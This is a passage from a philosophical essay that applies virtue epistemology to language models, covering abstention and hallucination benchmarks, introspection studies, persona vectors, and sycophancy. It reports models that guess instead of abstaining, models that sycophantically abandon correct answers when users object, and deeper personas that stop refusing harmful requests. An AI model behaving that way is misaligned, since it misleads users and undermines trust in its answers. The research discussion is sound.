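The expected score from answering is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model has an 80 percent chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If it has a 70 percent chance, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At 75 percent, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

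In the example with 1,000 questions, three models with the same first-order competence would get different scores. A model that answered everything would score 600 − (3 × 400) = −600. The model that always stated 60 percent confidence would abstain on every question and score 0. The model that could tell the two groups apart would answer only the first 500, getting about 475 right and 25 wrong, and score 475 − 75 = 400.

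If errors carry no penalty, the expected score for answering is *p*, the probability of being correct, so even a wild guess is better on average than abstaining, which scores zero. A model with no information about someone's birthday, for example, still has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the influential tests they examined mark answers this way. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

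Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to some hallucinations even if the training text contains no errors. When a birthday appears only once in the text, a model has no pattern it could use to distinguish the date from other plausible ones. They expect a pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of those in the text appear only once. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such birthdays, but tests that don't penalize wrong answers discourage abstaining.

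OpenAI's article about the paper compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three columns give percentages of questions, and the last two give the points each model would earn per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −201 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −56 |

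Without a penalty, o4-mini looks slightly better, though it made nearly three times as many errors. Neither model was working to a threshold of 75 percent, so the last column doesn't show how well either could follow the rule. But GPT-5-thinking-mini doesn't seem to have abstained at random. If o4-mini had answered a random 48 of every 100 questions, it would have got about 12 right, whereas GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22. If the two models would do about equally well when answering every question, GPT-5-thinking-mini was fairly good at choosing which ones to answer.

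AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, does penalise errors. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its main index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 0.5. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score at launch, 4.8, and only three of the models tested scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro reached about 13 later that month. It answered a little over half of the questions correctly and about 88 percent of the rest incorrectly, though it could have abstained. In Sosa's terms, it was a much better shot than other hunters but took nearly every shot. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures don't show how often current ones guess.

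A model that abstains to avoid losing points can still be exercising an *epistemic* competence. Someone might object that the points are an outside benefit, and Sosa says that outside benefits, such as feeding a hunter's starving family, don't affect how good her shot is as a shot. But the points affect only how confident the model must be before it answers. Its estimate of its own chance of being right should be the same whether the penalty for an error is 3 points or 9, and second-order competence consists mostly in the accuracy of that estimate.

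The right threshold for knowledge is a separate problem. Sosa thinks people share a rough standard for when to store a belief, which lets us rely on our memories later and on strangers' directions. No such standard exists for chatbots, and a threshold that suits a pub quiz would be too low for questions about drug doses.

### Detecting that an answer is available

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether their answer would be right. The models predicted this well for questions like those in training, but were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

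The last test is closest to Diana's situation, because she has to assess a shot before she takes it. The models' predictions also rose when the prompt contained a document with relevant information, as we would expect if they were responding to their situation and not just to the topic. But the models are several generations old and needed special training to make these predictions.

A model may make good predictions without using them. Ferrando and colleagues (2024) provide evidence of a causal link in *Do I Know This Entity?* They examined versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using a tool that separates a network's activity into distinct features. Some features were active when the prompt named a sports player, film, city or song that the model could recall facts about, and others were active when it could recall nothing about the one named.

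When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat version of the model declined to answer questions about things it knew. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about unfamiliar names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers had found both features in the base model, before any chatbot training. This suggests that later training in when to decline used a signal that pretraining had already produced.

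So at least some models have a mechanism that tracks whether information is available and affects whether they answer. In this respect, such a model resembles Cara more than Ben. But the mechanism mostly tracks whether a name is familiar, and being able to answer a question about someone takes more than recognising their name.

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question without knowing the answer. The model contains units that make it decline to answer by default, and other units that respond to familiar names and suppress the first group. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. It apparently recognised his name, which switched off the default refusal, but it couldn't recall a paper of his. Diana would make a similar mistake if she shot whenever she saw a deer, without judging whether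 she could hit it.

Sosa says that people must assess their skill, shape and situation, even if quickly and subconsciously, to judge whether they are likely to succeed. Researchers could test for this in a model by keeping the name in a question familiar while varying these three factors. For example, they could ask where a famous physicist was born and then where her second cousin was born. They could also raise the temperature setting and tell the model they had done so, or warn it that the archive it was searching had been deliberately falsified. A model with second-order competence would abstain more often as its chance of success fell, whereas one that only detected familiar names would answer equally often in every case.

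### Using confidence without talking about it

A model's statement that it is 80 percent sure is weak evidence of how it assesses itself, because models learn to imitate the way people talk about confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoids this problem by adapting methods from research on animals, which can't report their confidence. *Metacognition* means awareness or control of one's own thinking. In one of his games, a model chooses whether to answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose accuracy it has seen. It does best if it answers the questions it will get right and passes the rest to the teammate.

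In another game, the model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and gets a second chance, but the prompt doesn't include that answer. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. Ackerman finds increasingly strong evidence of both abilities in leading models released since early 2024, but he finds that the abilities are coarse, depend on the context and seem different in kind from those of people.

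The first game tests guidance more directly than a stated percentage does, because the model's self-assessment counts only if it changes what the model does. The experiment must rule out the easier strategy of passing on any question that would be hard for most people or models, since a model can follow it without assessing its own ability. The most informative questions are those that the tested model gets wrong and similar models get right, or the reverse.

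Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested a different kind of self-knowledge in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activity that corresponded to a concept, added it to a model's internal activity while the model was working on something else, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. At the most favourable settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20 percent of the time, but it almost never reported one when he hadn't added any.

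In a related experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually replied that it was an accident. When he also added the corresponding concept to the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. So its answer depended partly on its earlier activity, not only on how odd the word looked.

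This is evidence of a limited kind of introspection, but it isn't yet second-order competence in Sosa's sense. You can notice a thought about bread without knowing whether you are right about the capital of Palau. Cara can judge from her past results that she is good at capitals, without observing her own brain. A model could also assess itself well if its prompt contained a record of its results. Introspection would help most with new kinds of question, for which there is no record.

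### Whether machines can only simulate reflection

Some philosophers accept that a machine's answers can be apt but think that it can't have reflective knowledge. In *Ni animales ni máquinas*, Caamaño Alegre (2024) uses Sosa's theory to argue that people share aptness with animals and machines, while reflective knowledge seems exclusively human. She associates reflective knowledge with consciousness, the freedom to choose what to investigate and how, the ability to value knowledge, and responsibility for what one believes. She thinks that machines can simulate these but have none of them. She doesn't claim that human knowledge is the only kind.

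Whether a simulation differs from the real thing depends on what it simulates. A flight simulator does not fly, but a program that simulates a bookkeeper's additions really does add. A machine that imitates reflection may not really reflect if reflection is conscious experience. But if reflection is an assessment of risk that determines whether to answer, then a machine really does reflect when it assesses risk accurately and acts on its assessments.

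Sosa's theory supports both descriptions, at different levels. An unconscious machine can't have the highest degree of reflective knowledge, which requires conscious thought, but the modest degree has no such requirement. Kornblith has suggested that if an implicit perspective on one's own reliability is enough, other animals probably have one too. The same reasoning could apply to a model with the mechanism that Ferrando and colleagues found. But a model without intentions couldn't make fully apt judgments, and a model without beliefs wouldn't have even the modest degree of reflective knowledge.

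Models sometimes only simulate self-assessment. A model might say "I'm not certain, but I believe it's Canberra" because people often write that way, and say it as often when it is right as when it is wrong. In the experiments on Gemma 2, altering an internal signal changed whether the model declined to answer the same question, which shows that not all declining is simulation of this kind.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, also denies that models have reflective justification, but on the grounds that they reliably pass on information whose reflective basis people have already established. This describes a model's answer about Ada Lovelace's birthday well, but it describes self-assessment less accurately. Nobody had written down in the training text which birthdays this network would be able to recall, because the network didn't exist yet. A signal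 that tracks what it can recall must therefore come from the network itself, or from developers who tested it and trained it on the results.

*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models' outputs aren't knowledge because they lack reflective regulation, normative commitment and resistance to revision. Resistance to revision is the easiest of these to test. If a model correctly says that Australia's capital is Canberra but switches to Sydney when a user objects without giving a reason, any assessment it made of its first answer no longer guides it. That would count against the model's knowing full well, but one model's failing wouldn't prove that machines can only simulate reflection. The paper's claim that reflective control remains "a distinctly human function" is harder to accept as it stands, given the evidence that some models use internal confidence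 signals to decide when to answer.

The talk abstract *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?* distinguishes slow, controlled thought from fast, automatic thought, and treats monitoring one's own thinking as a virtue of the slow kind. It holds that AI models lack this dual structure but that a competent one would need virtues of both kinds. Models that write out their reasoning at least partly have this structure, since they can produce a quick answer, check it and replace it before they reply.

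Being able to revise an answer also matters for the stronger benefits that Sosa claims for reflection. In *Agent-Awareness in Reflective Knowledge*, Mason draws on the philosopher Richard Moran to distinguish two ways of being aware of your own beliefs. You can know about a belief as a fact about yourself, like your height, or you can treat it as something you are responsible for and can change if the evidence is against it. She argues that those benefits require the second kind of awareness.

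A model that estimates its chance of being right at 60 percent and abstains has something like the first kind of awareness. It treats its own reliability much as Diana treats the wind, as a condition that affects whether to shoot. To come closer to the second kind, it would have to reconsider the question when its confidence was low. For example, if it doubted its answer to 36 + 59, it would add the numbers again by another method and keep whichever result passed the check. A program can do this, but Mason's account also requires it to take responsibility for the answer. That depends on whether it is an agent, which measurements of calibration or abstention cannot settle.

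## Stable character in a model that plays personas

Someone can be reliable about a subject without seeming to know anything about it. In an example by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly puts a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and makes him believe its reading. When the air is at 20 degrees, he thinks it is 20 degrees, though he has no idea why and has never checked a thermometer. Temp was right only because a helper adjusted the room's temperature to match his beliefs, but Truetemp's beliefs follow the temperature, as they should. Lehrer still concludes that Truetemp doesn't know what the temperature is.

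The Truetemp case is a problem for virtue reliabilists because the device is inside Truetemp and makes it very likely that he is right. By Sosa's 2007 definition, he seems to have a competence, and his beliefs seem to manifest it. Plantinga's Alvin, whose brain lesion makes him believe that he has a brain lesion, raises a similar problem.

### Stable and integrated dispositions

Greco's solution is that a disposition must belong to the knower's *cognitive character* before its successes count as the knower's own. It has to be stable and integrated with the knower's other dispositions. Eyesight meets both conditions. It usually lasts for decades, and it works together with touch, memory and reasoning. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, but we don't believe it is bent, because we can feel that it is straight.

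The lesion fails because the belief it causes is unconnected to anything else its victim perceives, remembers or infers. Truetemp's device might also last for decades, so Greco could exclude him only for lack of integration.

It is less clear how much integration knowledge requires. On a strong reading, the disposition must actually cooperate with the others. For example, Truetemp would have to compare his thoughts with thermometers and learn when to trust them. On a weaker reading, it is enough that his other dispositions *would* correct the device. Suppose a fault made him think it was 30 degrees while he was looking at deep snow. If he would give up the belief, the device is integrated in the weaker sense, even if it never goes wrong.

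The weaker reading fits ordinary perception better. A two-year-old who sees her cup hasn't compared her eyesight with anything, but she would stop believing the cup was there if she reached out and felt nothing. The disadvantage is that a Truetemp who would respond to the snow counts as knowing the temperature. That seems acceptable, since he is much more like someone with a good sense of temperature than like the victim of the lesion.

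### One network that answers in many voices

Training adjusts all of a language model's parameters together, rather than implanting a separate device. But the model's answers can vary a great deal with the character it presents. Asked plainly how long swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach, a model may correctly answer that it passes through within days. Told to write as a schoolboy who believes every playground story, it may answer seven years. If a user says the answer is seven years, it may agree out of sycophancy.

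A person who gave these three answers in one afternoon wouldn't seem to have a settled view about gum. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but think the instability of the models' outputs across prompts counts against stable, belief-like states. If all three answers come from a single knower, that knower looks unstable. They might instead come from different knowers, each possibly stable, but then we have to decide which one deserves credit for a right answer.

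### What has the competence

David Chalmers discusses a closely related problem in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers avoids arguing about whether models have real beliefs by using the weaker notion of a *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the flat it cleans. Chalmers asks which entity has the quasi-beliefs that a chatbot expresses, and we can also ask which entity has the competences it displays.

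Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out Chalmers's candidates. One is the model, the network defined by its architecture and weights. Another is the hardware, but a company may process successive messages of one conversation in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip may work on many conversations at once. Chalmers prefers the conversation, or more exactly a *thread*, a series of processing steps that each inherit the conversation so far. The abstract of his Selfridge Lecture on the subject for Lehigh University describes chatbots as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads".

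If the competence belongs to the network, its ability to recall capitals is seated in the weights and is the same in every conversation, while the persona is part of its shape. The network then gets the credit for answering "Paris", whichever persona it answers in. Chalmers objects that a model is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently in different contexts. The first two objections matter little for credit, because we can credit the network as it runs, and an ability needn't change while it is being used. The third is more serious, but a disposition can be stable even if the behaviour it produces varies, as when a bilingual person always answers in the language of the question.

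If the thread has the competence, the competence is no older than the conversation. That makes sense for something the model learned from the user, such as the rules of a card game she has just invented, which only this thread can apply. It makes less sense for recalling the capital of France, because that ability depends on weights the thread shares with every other conversation the model is having.

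Threads also pose a problem when a company switches models mid-conversation. Chalmers holds that the thread continues, but Beckmann and Butlin think that a new mind takes over. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and a representation of "rabbit" became active before it had written a word. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the text but not this internal plan, and might end the line differently. Congdon imagines two models supplying alternate tokens. If one wrote "Can" and the other "berra", there would be one thread and one correct answer, but the competence would be based in two networks. On Sosa's definition, we would have to credit either both networks or a system made up of both.

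The remaining candidate is the assistant, the helpful character that developers train a chatbot to present. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character. They propose two views on which personas mark the boundaries between minds. On the first, a mind is the part of a single conversation in which one persona is active. On the second, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a persona's behaviour in any conversation. They take both views seriously, along with the view that each conversation with one model is a mind, and don't choose among the three.

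The choice affects how reliable the performer is. Suppose a model gives 800 answers as the assistant, of which 760 are right, and 200 answers in the role of the schoolboy, of which 60 are right. The network's accuracy is 82 percent, but the assistant's is 95 percent. Scoring each persona separately is useful if we want to know how far to trust the assistant, but it can be abused. If we could attribute every false answer to some other persona, the assistant would never be wrong. We therefore need a way to identify a persona that doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct.

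Another question is whether a persona is real enough to have a competence. *Fictionalism about Personas* argues that personas are fictional characters the model generates. If Arthur Conan Doyle had Sherlock Holmes state a fact about a poison, Doyle, or whoever he learned it from, would deserve the credit for getting it right, because Holmes doesn't exist. On this view, credit for the assistant's answers would go back to the network. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the plausibility of the opposite view, that such characters can have beliefs and persist through a conversation. They are replying to Jonathan Birch, who thinks the characters are an illusion because several models in different places may help to produce a single character.

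The network seems the best candidate for credit when a model recalls facts or does sums. The mechanisms that explain why the model correctly answers "Paris" or 95 are in the weights, and more than one persona can use them. For traits such as carefulness or honesty, the persona is a better candidate, because the network can produce careful and careless characters equally well.

### Truthfulness as a trait

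Some evidence suggests that truthfulness is a trait in this sense, which a model has or lacks across many subjects at once. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) note that many different people and organisations wrote the training text. If those who are accurate about one subject tend to be accurate about others, and also write in similar ways, a model can predict text better by inferring whether the writer belongs to this group. It would then answer as that kind of writer would.

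Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a language model from 2023, with questions that many people answer wrongly. They first trained a simple classifier to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true, using only the network's activity while it processed the question. The classifier did better than chance, scoring about 65 percent on F1, a standard measure of classification. Because Alpaca hadn't answered yet, they think the classifier was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it. For example, the question "Why does swallowed gum stay in your stomach for seven years?" may lead a model to answer the way people who believe the myth would.

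They then trained Alpaca further on either true or false answers to about 650 of the questions, and tested it on 164 others that shared no facts with them and on 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions. As a check, they trained it on ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Further training | Main test, graded by a model | Main test, graded by people | Other misconceptions, graded by people |
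|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Training the model to give true answers made it more truthful, while training it only to answer questions did not. The effect on the main test is large. On the other misconceptions, the rise from 54.2 to 59.4 percent is well within the margin of error of about 11 points, though the fall to 30.7 percent is not. Joshi and colleagues mention that many questions in the main test contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. The model could therefore have learned to contradict people rather than to be truthful. Questions with true assumptions would help distinguish the two, because a model that just contradicts people would get them wrong.

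To find out where a general trait of truthfulness could come from, researchers trained small networks on invented arithmetic. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one. If a symbol's true meaning was addition and its false meaning subtraction, for example, applying it to 3 and 2 gave either 5 or 1. In one version of the training text, two of four imaginary writers used the true meaning of every symbol at least 80 percent of the time, and the other two at most 20 percent. In the other version, each writer was truthful about different symbols. Networks trained on the first version had internal activity that made it easier to predict whether they would answer truthfully. So a network can learn truthfulness as a general trait if some of the writers it learns from are truthful in general.

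A trait of this kind fits Greco's notion of character better than a list of separate facts does. But in Alpaca the trait depended partly on the wording of the question, and 650 false answers were enough to reverse it.

### Locating a persona inside a network

Beckmann and Butlin describe two studies that identify personas by a network's internal activity, without relying on whether its answers are right. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and calculated the difference in its activity. This difference is a direction in the space of the network's possible states. They found seven such directions in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The main three were for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. Pushing a network's activity either way along one of these directions changes its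 behaviour in many unrelated contexts.

A direction for hallucination is interesting to virtue epistemologists because it suggests that a tendency to make things up resembles carelessness in a person, which affects their work on any subject. But the directions weren't fully separate, since they tended to shift together when Chen and colleagues trained the models further.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, and averaged each model's internal activity in each role. They looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation in Gemma 2, while the other two models needed 8 and 19. The direction that accounted for the most variation was similar in all three models. Roles such as teacher and librarian were at one end, near the model's ordinary behaviour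 as an assistant, and roles such as ghost and demon were at the other.

Lu and colleagues tracked Qwen 3's activity along this axis during a conversation in which a user gradually encouraged it to focus on its own experience. The activity moved steadily away from the assistant's end, and the model eventually claimed to be conscious. When the researchers kept activity along the axis from falling below a set level, the claims disappeared.

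Beckmann and Butlin then tested how a persona lasts from one reply to the next. In a similar conversation with Qwen 3, they left the text unchanged but moved the activity that the model had stored from its own earlier replies towards the assistant's end. When asked "who are you?" ten times in each condition, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model always called itself a language model. Beckmann and Butlin describe the result as preliminary, and it comes from one model.

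These findings suggest that the assistant persona is more stable than the variety of voices implies. It has a measurable location in the network, and in the conversation with Qwen 3, the model moved away from it only under sustained pressure. But a user could still dislodge it in one conversation, which makes it less stable than most people's characters. The ghost experiment measured how the model described itself, so it doesn't show that the model would have named the wrong capital for Australia.

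### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy directly affects the accuracy of answers. If a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, then switches to Sydney merely because a user objects, its first answer may still have been apt, just as an archer's hit remains skilful if someone later convinces her that she missed. But the model no longer gives the correct answer, and if it ever believed that answer, the belief didn't last long enough to be of much use.

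A sycophantic model can also end up with the right answer. If it first says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the user replies "No, Canberra", it will agree. It would have agreed just as readily to Melbourne, so its new answer is true because the user was right, and the user deserves the credit.

A model should still change its answers, but only in response to evidence. For example, Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Nur-Sultan back to Astana in 2022, so a model with older training text should give up "Nur-Sultan" if a user cites the law that changed the name. As with Ben's check on his own memory, giving way to objections helps only if the model abandons a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

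Sycophancy also reveals a gap in the weaker reading of Greco's requirement. When a model drops "Canberra" to please a user, one of its dispositions corrects another, which satisfies that reading but makes the model a worse source. Greco needs the correcting dispositions to respond to evidence, as Truetemp's eyesight does when he sees the snow. A disposition to please doesn't qualify, even if it is well connected to the model's other dispositions.

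### False answers in a role

When a model playing a character gives a false answer, the model may lack the relevant competence or may not be using it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it won't break if someone drops it. Similarly, an actor playing Charles Darwin can say that tiny particles called gemmules carry heredity, as Darwin believed, without forgetting about DNA.

Congdon doubts that this defence works for language models. He says that if he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", which makes them look like predictions about a context rather than psychological states. But an actor's lines change just as fast, so the comparison with an actor depends on whether something inside the model stays the same while its output changes.

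Beckmann and Butlin report conflicting findings on whether adopting a persona changes what a model represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues found that when models convincingly played historical figures such as Darwin, their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. Lampinen and colleagues found that the persona affects a direction in the network's activity that separates claims the model represents as true from those it represents as false. Beckmann and Butlin reconcile these results by distinguishing shallow roles, which are more like acting, from deeper personas, which are more like a change of character. For example, the assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on his character more deeply does not.

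Researchers can look for an unused competence without examining the network. Suppose a model in the role of a schoolboy answers 20 questions with two options each. If it doesn't have the information, it should get about 10 right. If it gets all 20 wrong, it almost certainly has the information, because guessing would produce that result about once in a million attempts, and a model has to identify the right answer to avoid it so consistently.

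The Alpaca model trained on false answers is harder to classify. The test that separates seat from shape assigns to the seat whatever only more training could restore, so by that test the model has lost part of its competence. But training on 650 false answers is unlikely to have erased what the model had stored about unrelated subjects. It seems more accurate to say that the training made the model stop using that information, much as a long illness can keep a musician from playing without destroying her skill.

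Telling a model that it is an expert may improve its accuracy or only change its tone. Suppose it gets 700 of 1,000 geography questions right when asked plainly, and 760 when told that it is a professor of geography. The instruction contains no geography, so the extra correct answers must come from what was already in the weights. The prompt has put the model in better shape to use its competence, and credit for those answers still belongs to the network. If the score stays at 700 but the answers sound more authoritative, the prompt has changed only the tone, and users may trust the model more than they should.

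### Whether a model's dispositions check one another

Integration also requires different parts of the network to have access to the same information. A language model shares information widely within a conversation. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, "Michael Jordan plays", the network carries the first name forward to the surname, combines them, retrieves the fact that he plays basketball, and passes that on to the point where it predicts the next word. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a prediction made after 100 tokens can draw on 64,000 separate channels from earlier in the text (8 in each of 80 layers, for each of the 100 tokens).

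Integration in Greco's sense requires more than shared information. Everyone in an office can read the notice board, but if two notices give different times for a meeting, someone still has to spot the conflict and find out which is right. To show that a model's dispositions are integrated, we need evidence that when two of them conflict, the model tends to follow the better supported one.

The evidence on this is mixed. Millière and Buckner cite work by Kim and colleagues on syllogisms, short arguments such as "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", which is invalid even though its conclusion is true. Kim and colleagues found that models can form a general mechanism for judging such arguments regardless of topic, but that a model's stored information about the world can override it. People make the same mistake, and the habit behind it is often sensible. Someone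 who adds up a grocery bill and gets a million pounds should distrust their arithmetic. The override therefore shows two dispositions interacting in a way that is useful for checking a grocery bill but harms performance in logic.

Levinstein and Herrmann looked for representations of truth that were consistent across related sentences. Millière and Buckner report that classifiers trained to detect such representations did worse than chance when tested on negations of the same statements. If a network represented "Paris is in France" as true, we would expect it to represent "Paris is not in France" as false. But the problem may be with the classifiers rather than the network, since the classifiers may have learned to detect simple, positive sentences instead of true ones.

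The best evidence for integration comes from self-assessment. In Gemma 2, a signal that a name is unfamiliar can stop the model from answering, so one disposition checks another, as Greco requires. On the weaker reading, then, recall in some models is at least partly integrated, much more so than the belief caused by the lesion. The stronger reading requires such checking to be common, and a handful of mechanisms in a few models can't establish that.

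### People are inconsistent too

Before concluding that models lack the stable character knowledge requires, we should ask how stable human character is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Alfano argues that the following three claims can't all be true:

- Almost everyone knows quite a lot.
- Knowledge is true belief that manifests intellectual virtue.
- Most people's intellectual dispositions are not virtues, because trivial and irrelevant circumstances easily affect them.

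He calls the third claim *epistemic situationism*. His evidence includes experiments in which people's beliefs depended on slight changes in their mood, or on whether everyone else in the room agreed. A person who abandons a correct answer because the rest of the group gave a different one behaves very much like a sycophantic model.

Some of the replies from virtue epistemologists would help models as well as people. Fairweather and Montemayor argue that the mental shortcuts Alfano criticises are often more reliable than the formal methods people tend to misuse. The same could be true of the rules of thumb that language models use in arithmetic. Samuelson and Church think that shortcuts are reliable when slower, deliberate thought monitors them. A model could imitate this by checking its answer before replying. Nathan King defends Zagzebski's theory by pointing out that it requires only the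 motivated inquiry a virtuous person would carry out, not a fully developed virtue. This defence extends to models only if they can have the motive.

Another reply places more of the responsibility on a person's surroundings. Alfano and Skorburg suggest that we can make some mental shortcuts more reliable by better organising the information people encounter. Developers can do this more thoroughly for a model than anyone can for a person. They can give it instructions before each conversation, or limit how far its activity may move from the assistant's end of the axis. If the model then gives a correct answer that it would otherwise have abandoned, the developers deserve some of the credit for its steadiness. But the model still deserves the credit for recalling Canberra, because the limit contains no information about Australia.

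Turri replies that knowledge doesn't require reliable dispositions. If he is right, a model that abandons its answer when the next user objects may still have known the answer when it gave it.

A persona can change a model more than a mood changes a person. A bad mood may make someone hasty, but it doesn't make her believe she is a ghost, and one sentence from a stranger rarely changes her whole manner of answering. But Alfano's evidence concerns inference and traits such as open-mindedness much more than eyesight or simple memory. People in any mood can see a cup on the table. Likewise, a model may still recall the capital of France after a change of persona that turns it from careful to careless. Sosa's animal knowledge requires only that abilities like recall be stable. A virtue responsibilist who wants open-mindedness or intellectual honesty from a model needs its character to be stable,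 and a persistent user can take that stability away.
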